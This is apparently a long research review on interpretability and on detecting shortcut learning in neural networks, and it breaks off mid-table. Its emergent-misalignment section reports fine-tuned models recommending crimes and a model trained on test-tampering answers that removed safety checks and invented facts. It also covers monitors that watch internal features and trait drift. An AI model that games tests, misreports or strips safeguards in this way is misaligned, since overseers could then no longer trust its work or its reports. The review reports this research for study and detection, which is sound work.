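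Explanations can still tell models apart, because "stable" here means giving every model the same ranking, and someone comparing models needs rankings that can differ. The theorem does affect how to interpret a change in ranking. If two correlated features are interchangeable, their order can flip in half of all comparisons between retrained copies, so a flip after retraining is weak evidence that anything important has changed. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting interchangeable features as tied. The average describes what the training process tends to produce, but like Bensmail's averaged gene panels, it may not describe the model in use.

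### How far planted cues resemble natural ones

Planted cues are usually stronger and simpler than natural ones. Adebayo and colleagues' cut-offs exclude models with spurious scores between 0.1 and 0.85, which rely on a cue only some of the time. Many real models probably fall in that range, since a natural cue, such as the hospital where an X-ray was taken, only partly predicts the label. Planted cues also tend to appear one at a time and to be mostly unrelated to the true signal, whereas natural cues can overlap with it.

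The later studies come closer to natural conditions. Bolaños and colleagues used real combinations of sounds but chose clips in which the sounds always occurred together. Delzer and Bender used real differences between hospitals and made them more predictive. Their follicle data kept one natural cue, size, at its natural strength. Growing follicles tend to be larger, but experts classify them by their layers of cells. SpRAy's labels for follicle size were much less accurate than its labels for the brightness of the artificial backgrounds. A tool's success with a bright tag or a plain background therefore does not reliably predict how it will perform on natural cues.

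With natural cues, researchers need some other standard for judging an explanation. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, used boxes that people had drawn around the objects in ImageNet photographs. Their networks divide a picture into 196 patches. The researchers removed one patch at a time and measured how far the network's confidence in the correct class fell. They then calculated

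(largest fall from a patch outside the box) / (largest fall from a patch inside the box).

A value above 1 suggests that the network relies more on something outside the object. The method found watermarks and background details that several networks relied on. It also showed that networks of the same design can differ substantially in how much they rely on such cues, depending on their training.

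A box is only a rough substitute for knowing the true cue. Some backgrounds carry legitimate information, and a shortcut inside the box, such as the size of a follicle, would count as part of the object. Removing one patch may also have little effect if the cue covers much of the picture, because the other patches still contain it.

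## Predicting behaviour on new data from a model's internals

An attribution map or a list of clusters explains answers that a model has already given. An early warning requires examining the model on in-distribution (ID) data alone, forecasting how it will behave on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and then checking the forecast. The check can show that the forecast is wrong, which makes it a stricter test than whether an explanation looks plausible.

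### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. A string is valid under each rule if

Counting rule: o(n) = c(n)

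Nesting rule: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

The nesting rule therefore also rejects any string that closes a bracket before opening it.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( ) | Accept | Accept | ID and training data |
| ( ( | Reject | Reject | ID and training data |
| ) ( | Accept | Reject | OOD data only |

A model can score 100% on the in-distribution (ID) strings with either the nesting rule or the counting rule. On the out-of-distribution (OOD) strings, Li and colleagues treated rejection as the correct answer, so a model that always uses the nesting rule scores 100% and a model that uses only the counting rule scores 0%.

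The researchers trained 270 models, 15 with different random seeds for each combination of depth (one, two or three layers), attention heads per layer (two or four) and weight decay (three strengths). All 270 reached at least 99% ID accuracy. On the OOD strings, 66 scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%, but only three models rejected every string. None of the one-layer models learned the nesting rule.

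Eighteen one-layer models followed an odder rule on OOD strings, accepting any that began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on ID strings, because it would accept half of the invalid ones and score only about 75%. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the finished model suppresses it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, even a perfect account of why a model gives its answers on ID data could fail to predict its answers on other data.

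### Forecasting the rule from attention

An attention head sets how much the computation at one position draws on each earlier position. These models produce their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues looked at how each head spread its attention from that marker over the string. In the string `())(()`, the number of open brackets after each position is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. The third position is a *violation* because more brackets have closed than opened by that point. Many invalid ID strings also contain violations.

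A head tracks violations in a string if it gives every violation more attention than any other position, or gives every violation less. The researchers called a head *hierarchical* if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both violations and other positions. They predicted that a model with at least one hierarchical head on ID data would follow the nesting rule on OOD data.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head nested, meaning their OOD accuracy was above 50%, and 68% of the models that nested had such a head. The 96% is weaker evidence than it seems, because few of the two-layer models leaned towards counting. The researchers also tested their predictors on models that had not been used to fit the predictors. The table gives each predictor's AUC for ranking nesting models above the others.

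| Predictor | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the average position a head attends to, do not account for nesting. The training settings are depth, number of heads and weight decay.

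Anyone who had already trained enough models with the same settings could therefore make a better forecast of a new model's behaviour without looking inside it. The internals were useful when the settings were unfamiliar, though a forecast with an AUC of 0.73 still ranks a nesting model below a non-nesting one about a quarter of the time. They are also useful when the settings are identical, as they usually are for retrained copies, because the settings then cannot distinguish the copies.

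Li and colleagues tested that case with 79 larger transformers trained on the question-forming task that Qin and colleagues used. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds. The researchers looked in the first three of the six layers for an attention head that, just before the question began, put more than 20% of its attention on the main verb's auxiliary in at least 80% of in-distribution sentences. Fifty-nine models had such a head, and its presence predicted whether a model followed the hierarchical rule, with an AUC of 0.76.

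The precision was 0.76 and the recall 0.85, which imply that about 53 of the 79 models (67%) favoured the hierarchical rule. The share was about 76% among models with the head and about 40% among those without it. Finding the head should therefore make a developer only slightly more confident that a model uses the hierarchical rule.

All these forecasts also relied on knowledge that a developer may lack. The researchers had to know the two candidate rules to define a hierarchical head. Computing the attention statistics did not require knowing the rules, but the predictor that used them was trained on other models whose OOD behaviour the researchers had already measured.

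### A predictor need not be a cause

Li and colleagues next asked whether the hierarchical heads produced the nesting behaviour. They flattened the attention in every head, so that it drew equally on all earlier positions, and measured accuracy again. The result depended on the type of head:

- *Violation-detecting heads* always favour violations. In models with these heads, flattening the attention lowered OOD accuracy.
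- *Sign-matching heads* favour violations only if the string ends with more closing than opening brackets. Otherwise they favour the other positions. In models with these heads, flattening the attention *raised* OOD accuracy.

Both types were more common in models that nested. Yet the sign-matching heads seemed to work against the rule that their presence predicted.

This reversal holds only when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on OOD strings. When they classified heads on ID strings, as a forecaster would have to, flattening tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types. Part of the reason may be that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ID strings switched to favouring violations on OOD strings. The heads that a forecaster could have found in advance therefore mostly supported nesting.

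The question-forming models are better evidence that heads can predict a model's behaviour without causing it. Ablating their predictive heads changed average out-of-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage point and left in-distribution accuracy at 100%. Still, other components may have compensated for the ablated heads.

Flattening the attention in the bracket models reduced in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on out-of-distribution accuracy. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). The small change on the ordinary test set therefore didn't show that these attention heads were unimportant. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backups that work on familiar strings but are unreliable on new ones.

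They argue that researchers should judge an interpretation partly by whether it predicts behaviour on unseen data, even if it fails a causal test. Genetics has a precedent: studies linked red hair to a different tolerance of painkillers without first tracing the mechanism. This standard is reasonable for an early warning, which only needs to predict correctly. But a correlation found in one group of models may not hold in the next, because a new training method could produce the heads without the rule, or the reverse. The link was already weaker under unfamiliar settings, where AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.73. Knowing the cause also helps a developer decide what to fix.

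### Ranking image classifiers by their circuits

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, made forecasts for larger networks. For each class of image, they extracted a *circuit*, the small set of neurons and connections behind the network's answers for that class. They did this separately for different styles of image and compared the circuits across styles. If S_ij is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in another, then

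alignment score = (average of S_ij where i = j) − (average of S_ij where i ≠ j).

Suppose a network's circuits for the same class have an average similarity of 0.8 across styles, and its circuits for different classes have an average similarity of 0.3. Its score is the difference, 0.5. A low score means either that the network uses different circuits for the same class when the style changes, or that it uses similar circuits for different classes.

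Across 48 classifiers, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on out-of-distribution data. Three older measures compare activations without accounting for the connections between neurons, and the best of them reached 0.58.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the ranking becomes reliable as the number of sampled image styles, M, grows. The probability of putting two networks in the wrong order is at most

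σ² / (M·m²),

where m is the true gap between their average scores and σ measures how much that gap varies from style to style. This guarantees the correct ranking by *score*. To get from there to a ranking by OOD accuracy, the researchers assume that a network with higher OOD accuracy always has a higher score. They support this assumption with experiments and a proof for the limiting case of perfect accuracy, but it is close to the very thing that a forecaster wants to know. The correlation of 0.88 suggests that it holds approximately.

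The 48 classifiers covered four designs, from a simple fully connected network to a vision transformer, and four training objectives. Networks this different are probably easier to tell apart than equally accurate networks of the same design, a comparison the experiment did not test separately.

### Predicting whether one answer is right

A developer may also want to know whether to trust a particular answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether an answer was correct using mechanisms that earlier research had found in language models. In one of their tasks, the model should complete a sentence such as "Then, Anna and Ben were working at the shop. Anna decided to give a book to" with the name that appears only once. To do so, the model computes whether that name came first or second,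 then outputs the name in that position.

*Counterfactual simulation* checks whether the model has computed this intermediate value properly:

1. Find where the model stores "first" or "second". The researchers copy part of the model's activations from one sentence into another, and search for the part that changes the answer exactly as the mechanism implies.
2. Run the model on the new sentence and take the stored value.
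3. Copy that value into many familiar sentences that the model completes correctly.
4. Measure how consistently the model now gives the answer that the value implies.

If r_old and r_new are the activations for a familiar sentence and the new one, the copying step is

r = (I − QᵀQ) r_old + QᵀQ r_new,

where the rows of Q are the directions that hold the stored value and I is the identity matrix. This replaces the value and leaves everything else about the familiar sentence unchanged. If the new sentence has produced a garbled value, the familiar sentences will give inconsistent answers, and the method predicts an error.

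*Value probing* takes less compute. The researchers train a linear classifier to tell "first" from "second" using the same directions, and use its confidence to predict whether the answer is correct. A value that falls between the two, or far from both, suggests that the answer may be wrong.

The other four tasks were deciding whether a price fell within a range, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and obeying an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter. The researchers mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They changed the prompts in ways that should not matter but made the model less accurate. For example, its accuracy on the name task fell from 98% to 83% when the prompts used Chinese names. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the table gives each method's AUC for telling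 them apart.

| Task and change | Model's confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Names, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Countries, different worked examples | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

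The ordinary probe is a linear classifier trained to separate right answers from wrong ones, using the activations at the end of the prompt. Its AUC was 0.955 on the original price questions but fell to 0.627 when they used a new currency symbol. The probe had apparently learned its own shortcut, an internal cue that went with right answers only on familiar prompts. A detector trained on in-distribution data can therefore have the same weakness as the model it monitors.

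Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. They do not say whether this gain is relative or in percentage points. The best earlier method, which used the model's confidence in the first words of its answer, averaged 0.72, so the new average would be 0.86 if the gain is in points and 0.82 if it is relative. The individual results fit 0.86 better, which would mean that the method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one about 86% of the time, compared with 72% for the best earlier method. This improvement does not mean that the language model answered more questions correctly.

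The method depends on knowing the mechanism. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues knew only how the model selects an option once it has an answer, and on the original questions simulation did slightly worse than the model's confidence (0.785 against 0.810). The method also predicts single answers from a fixed model. A developer could repeat the test on successive versions to see whether the known mechanism produces the answer less often, but the researchers did not try this.

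Huang and colleagues predicted which of one model's answers would be right, whereas Li and colleagues predicted which of many models would follow a rule. Their results therefore need not conflict, even though Huang and colleagues found that the features with a causal role were the most reliable predictors. Huang and colleagues also found activations in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. A feature can therefore have a causal role without being a useful warning.

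### A feature that rises before the test score

In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to recommend crimes. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside OpenAI's GPT-4o for the change that causes this.

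They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features, trained on the activations of the base model. They applied the same SAE before and after fine-tuning, so the features were directly comparable. The comparison had four steps:

1. Run both versions on 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour, and calculate how much each feature's average activation has changed.
2. Take the 1,000 features that rose most.
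3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it causes misalignment, and subtract it from the fine-tuned model's to see whether it reduces it.
4. Read the texts that activate the most effective features.

Ten features remained. The strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm. Among the models trained on synthetic advice and code, the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others.

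The feature also rose in some models that passed the misalignment test. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad data. When 5% of the examples were insecure code or subtly wrong health advice, the feature rose substantially, but the misalignment score was still 0%. The score first rose at 25% bad data in the health advice sets and at 75% in the code sets.

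In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated by tampering with tests or writing in the expected results. This model also scored 0% on the misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model trained on honest answers. Further behavioural tests found problems that the misalignment test had missed. The cheating model more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it could not access, removed safety checks and invented facts about events after its training data ended.

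These are the closest cases so far to a model's internals giving a warning before behavioural tests do, but both have limits. Each data mixture produced a separate model, so the experiment did not track whether a rising feature led to bad behaviour in any one model. The model trained on 5% bad data may have been becoming misaligned, or it may have carried a harmless trace of its training. The programming case is stronger because the model did misbehave. But other behavioural tests caught it, so the comparison shows that one behavioural test was too narrow, not that behavioural tests in general had to fail.

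Monitoring the toxic persona feature can also fail to detect misalignment. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on text written by people sometimes produced responses that were both incoherent and misaligned, but the feature was barely active in those models. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon.

They also found the feature by studying misbehaviour they already knew about. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. The researchers did not show that anyone could identify the harmful features in that list without a test for the behaviour, though someone reading through it might have noticed them. They describe their case as a relatively easy audit because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and had prominent effects.

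### Later tests of the persona account

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. It compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, to cancel out changes due to the subject itself. Features for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm and manipulation rose in all four models, while features for refusal and safety fell.

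But most of the 200 features that rose or fell the most had no obvious connection to alignment. Many concerned the structure of a conversation or particular words. The researchers read descriptions of the features and picked about 30 promising ones per model, of which 20% caused misalignment when strengthened. Reading the descriptions helped, since features drawn at random from the same lists almost never caused misalignment. How far a feature had shifted did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour, so an alarm based on the biggest shifts would mostly be triggered by irrelevant features.

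Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor without an SAE. They chose seven traits in advance: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model instructions that expressed it and instructions that contradicted it, and took the average difference in activations as the trait's direction, d. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and calculated

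drift along a trait = (average activation now − average activation before fine-tuning) · d.

For each model, the researchers used fine-tuning runs on four other datasets to train a predictor that estimates the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drifts. They called a checkpoint dangerous if its measured rate was above 6%.

On three new datasets, the monitor missed about four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on about five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). It did better than monitors built on SAE features. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it gave its first alarm at or before the checkpoint where behaviour crossed the 6% line. This count includes alarms at that same checkpoint, so it doesn't show how often the monitor gave advance warning. The clearer benefit is that the monitor takes less computation, because it needs only a reading of the activations,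 whereas the behavioural test needs the model to write many answers and another model to grade them.

Total drift by itself was a poor predictor of misaligned answers. Two runs of one model had drifted equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Harmless fine-tuning could also cause large drift, although the pattern across all seven traits still distinguished it from dangerous fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues warn that the monitor may need recalibrating for a different model design, training method or length of training.

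Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to forecast the effects of training from its first step. The measure of behaviour was a *margin*, how strongly the model prefers a misaligned answer to an aligned one:

margin = average log p(misaligned answer) − average log p(aligned answer).

This can detect small changes long before the model writes a misaligned answer. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the direction of the first training step predicted how the margin would change on different groups of prompts over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80.

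This mostly predicted which prompts were easiest to shift, rather than which training data were dangerous. Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code presented as material for a security course. The first step on the insecure version raised the margin towards misaligned answers slightly more. But when a language model judged the answers after training, models trained on the insecure version were misaligned 1.8–5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5–8.0%. Ranking the two datasets by the first step would therefore have put them in the wrong order. Ordinary chat data also raised the margin, and by more than insecure code did.

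Nadaf's interventions are better evidence that personas cause the misbehaviour. Removing a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad examples reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions made no difference. Removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the misalignment and the narrow behaviour may be hard to separate.

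### When sparse autoencoders are poor detectors

SAE features have often done worse than simpler tools as general detectors. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares SAE-based probes with ordinary probes, which learn directly from a model's activations. With 1,024 balanced training examples, adding SAE-based probes to the available methods slightly lowered performance. An SAE restricts a probe to a ready-made list of features, which helps little when there are enough examples to learn the right direction from the activations.

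*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examines whether a model's activations indicate that a question is answerable. On familiar data, the best sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were correct about 80% of the time and ordinary probes about 90%. A few SAE features matched the probe on one new dataset, but both methods did much worse on another. It would also be hard to predict which features would work on new data.

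SAE features depend on the text used to train the SAE. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers found a feature for refusing requests by training an SAE on chat conversations, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. So if a feature does not activate on new data, the model may have stopped using the concept, or the SAE may no longer describe the model well.

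These failures are consistent with the persona study because the tasks differ. An ordinary probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. An SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without anyone having to name them first. Wang and colleagues used such a list to form hypotheses, then tested them by changing the activations. There is less reason to use an SAE when the concept is known in advance, as it was for Nghiem and colleagues.

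### Interpretation as evaluation

Lee and colleagues argue that evaluating a model should include examining its mechanisms, because two models can behave identically for very different reasons. They think interpretability could help developers fix known faults, find faulty reasoning behind correct answers, and predict failures that no benchmark yet covers. But they say its claims must first meet three standards. Each claim must be *falsifiable*, meaning a test could prove it wrong; *reproducible*, meaning the same mechanism appears in other runs and on other data; and *predictive*, meaning it predicts what the model will do under new conditions.

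They then rate four families of methods. Concept bottleneck models are networks built to pass their decisions through concepts that people have chosen.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None meets all three standards. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, and the one for attention looks too harsh as a general rule. Li and colleagues used attention patterns to make forecasts that could have been wrong, and most were right. But they used small models and knew the two possible rules in advance. The rating may be fair for attention maps presented without a prediction.

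Lee and colleagues illustrate the remaining difficulty with a translation model. "Doctor" has no gender in English, but a Spanish translation needs a masculine or feminine form. Suppose every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form might then represent "doctor", which would be a bias, or "male", which would not. Ablating the neuron on sentences like those in the training data would show that it affects the translation, but telling which of the two it represents would require a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job.

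## Behavioural tests that set one cue against another

A behavioural test can tell apart two possible bases for a decision only if it includes inputs for which they lead to different answers. For the translation model, the sentence about a female doctor would be such an input.

In the theory section's example, one model follows a true cue, C, and the other follows a shortcut, S. To tell them apart, a tester collects or builds *conflict cases*, in which C points to one answer and S to another, and counts how often each model follows each cue. On 200 conflict cases, the C model never follows S and the S model always does, although both score 90% on the ordinary test. Testing each new version of a model on the same 200 cases would reveal a switch from C to S even if accuracy stayed flat. HANS, the challenge set on which 100 copies of BERT diverged, contains conflict cases, and the spurious score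 in the planted-shortcut experiments is also calculated from conflict cases.

### A cat's shape with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, built 1,280 conflict images with style transfer, which redraws one picture using the surface patterns of another. One image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The researchers used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then calculated

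shape bias = (answers matching the shape) / (answers matching the shape or the texture).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, and ResNet-50 had one of 22.1%. Retraining ResNet-50 on photographs redrawn in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, raised its shape bias to 81%. The same network design can therefore learn to classify mainly by shape or mainly by texture. However, the retrained network was less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, scoring 60.2% compared with the original's 76.1%.

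*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes what these images measure, because the borrowed texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage over the shape. The researchers removed cues one at a time instead. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut each picture into a coarse grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a finer grid, which also breaks up local shapes, ResNet-50 kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The paper concludes that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

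Removing a cue tests whether a model can manage without it, while setting it against another cue tests which one the model follows. The model from the theory section has a weight of 0.8 on C and 1.2 on S, so it follows S whenever the two conflict. If a tester removes S altogether, the model uses C and still scores 90%, from which the tester could conclude that S doesn't matter. Yet accuracy drops to 50% if S is present but unreliable. Similarly, ResNet-50's good score without texture shows that it can manage without texture, but texture may still often decide its answer when present.

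Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to measuring shape bias as a ratio, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same result as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They made separate pictures of clean shapes and clean textures, and scored each network by the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct class among its predictions. A correct first choice scores 1 and a correct second choice 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the older test but 0.49, or almost no preference, on the new one. However, the new test shows each cue by itself, so it measures how well a network can use each cue. A network that recognises both equally well may still favour one when they conflict.

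Kim and colleagues compressed ResNet models from 32 bits per weight to as few as 2. On the older test, the networks appeared to develop a growing preference for shape, but the new scores showed that they were getting worse at recognising both shape and texture. Someone who tracked only the ratio might have concluded that the networks were relying less on texture and more on shape.

### Small edits to ordinary examples

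Conflict cases can look natural. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small changes to existing test examples that would usually change the right answer. In one example, a sentence correctly says that one of two photographs shows two chow dogs of similar colour and pose facing each other. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats" makes the sentence false but leaves most of its wording, and any accidental cue in that wording, unchanged. The original and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, and a model's *consistency* is the share of sets in which it gets every example right.

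| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Which event came first? | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

To check whether the edits had simply made the examples harder, the researchers took the tests themselves on four of their ten datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the edited examples, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2.

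The last row of the table covers pairs of sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks", and "They demanded talks with great urgency", where it belongs to "demanded". If the model's successes on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right in about 30% of pairs (0.647 × 0.460, its accuracies on the two versions). It got both right in only 17.3%. A model that looked only at the words before "with" would attach the phrase to the same word both times and get exactly one version right. The low score therefore suggests that the model largely ignores the words after "with", as Gardner and colleagues also conclude.

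Other edits change only an incidental feature, so the right answer stays the same. *perturber* (2026) lists cases in which a doubled space or a typing error turned a correct multiple-choice answer into a wrong one. It includes only selected failures, so it gives no failure rate, and a flipped answer may only mean that the model was nearly undecided, as with compression. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that stronger models were largely robust to changes in the format and wording of 100 maths problems. They did much worse when an edit made a problem impossible and the right response was to decline to answer.

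*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of edit to 279 hard competition problems. Both changed the answer, but only one stopped the original solution method from working. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the original problems, 95.0% when the old method still worked and 78.5% when it didn't. One problem asks for the probability that three presenters in a group of ten at a round table are sitting in consecutive seats (1/12). The edited version puts the presenters in order and requires each to sit next to the one before, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes still answered 1/12. Problems edited this way were also harder, so reuse of the old method explains only part of the drop. After reading a sample of 20 errors, the researchers attributed about 40% of o1-mini's to reusing the old method.

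An edit that makes a problem easier avoids this difficulty. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the edited ones. People scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the edited ones. The more of a riddle the models could recite from memory, the worse they did on its edited version, which suggests that they were recalling the original solution. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually noticed that the trick had gone, so the result shows how these models perform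 when answering quickly, not the limit of what they can do.

### Edits and internal measurements on the same models

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested the behaviour of models that read images and also examined the internal workings of some of them. It used 554 pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models counted the parts correctly in 91.6% of the normal pictures and 49.5% of the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the edited pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%, so most of their errors came from what they knew about the objects rather than from an inability to count.

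Accuracy on normal pictures poorly predicted accuracy on edited ones. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures (96.9%) but scored 47.5% on the edited ones, below the open model Gemma-4-31B (64.6%). Similarly, in an earlier study, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), five models made no mistakes on 66 unaltered pictures but averaged 17.05% on altered ones.

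Alzahrani and colleagues then measured two open models' attention to the edited part of the picture just before they answered. It was 35.2% higher for correct answers than for wrong ones in one model, and 19.6% higher in the other. To test whether attention was the cause, the researchers strengthened it in 14 models, which raised accuracy on edited pictures by 3.3 points on average. That is a small part of the 42-point gap, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model, so attention only partly explains the problem that the behavioural test revealed.

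It is also hard to judge from internal changes alone whether an edit has affected the reasons for an answer. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that rewording a text without changing its meaning strongly shifted a model's internal representations, sometimes more than an edit that changed the meaning.

### The worst subgroup

A tester can often find conflict cases in ordinary data by dividing the test set into groups. Waterbirds, a standard dataset that Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, shows waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds in it appear on water, so a network can learn to go by the background. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a classifier on 1,000 such pictures:

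| Pictures | Number | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 450 | 90% | 96% |
| Landbirds on land | 450 | 90% | 94% |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 90% | 30% |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 90% | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |

The new version gets 45 more of the common pictures right and 45 more of the rare ones wrong, so average accuracy stays the same. *Worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group, falls from 90% to 30%. In general, if a group makes up a share p of the test set and its accuracy falls by d points, a gain of pd/(1 − p) points on the rest offsets the loss in the average. Here the two rare groups make up a tenth of the pictures and lose 45 points on average, so a gain of 5 points on the rest offsets their loss.

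Small groups make this score noisy. With 50 pictures and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 4 points, so a fall to 85% could easily be luck. The lowest of many noisy scores is also low by chance. If a developer divided the 1,000 pictures into 20 equal groups, a model equally good on all of them would typically score in the low 80s on its worst group. The developer also has to know that the background matters before dividing the pictures by background.

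### SpuriVerse

Yang and colleagues tried to find natural shortcuts without deciding beforehand what to look for. They started from the mistakes of a strong model and worked backwards to the cues:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong.
2. They asked GPT-4o which of these errors a misleading cue could explain, and what the cue was. This left 1,717 errors, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them.
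3. For each one, they generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it. The right answer was the same in all twenty.
4. They kept a case if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

The result was 124 patterns, about 1% of the original errors. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine and the model's output is that it is raining.

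The generated images are much stronger evidence than a list of plausible explanations, but ten images per condition is a small sample. A model that was right half the time with or without the cue would still show a gap of three or more images in the expected direction about 13% of the time, and each case had three models, any of which could show such a gap. Some of the 124 patterns may therefore be due to chance.

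Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the original images, the generated images containing the cue, and ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Original images | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
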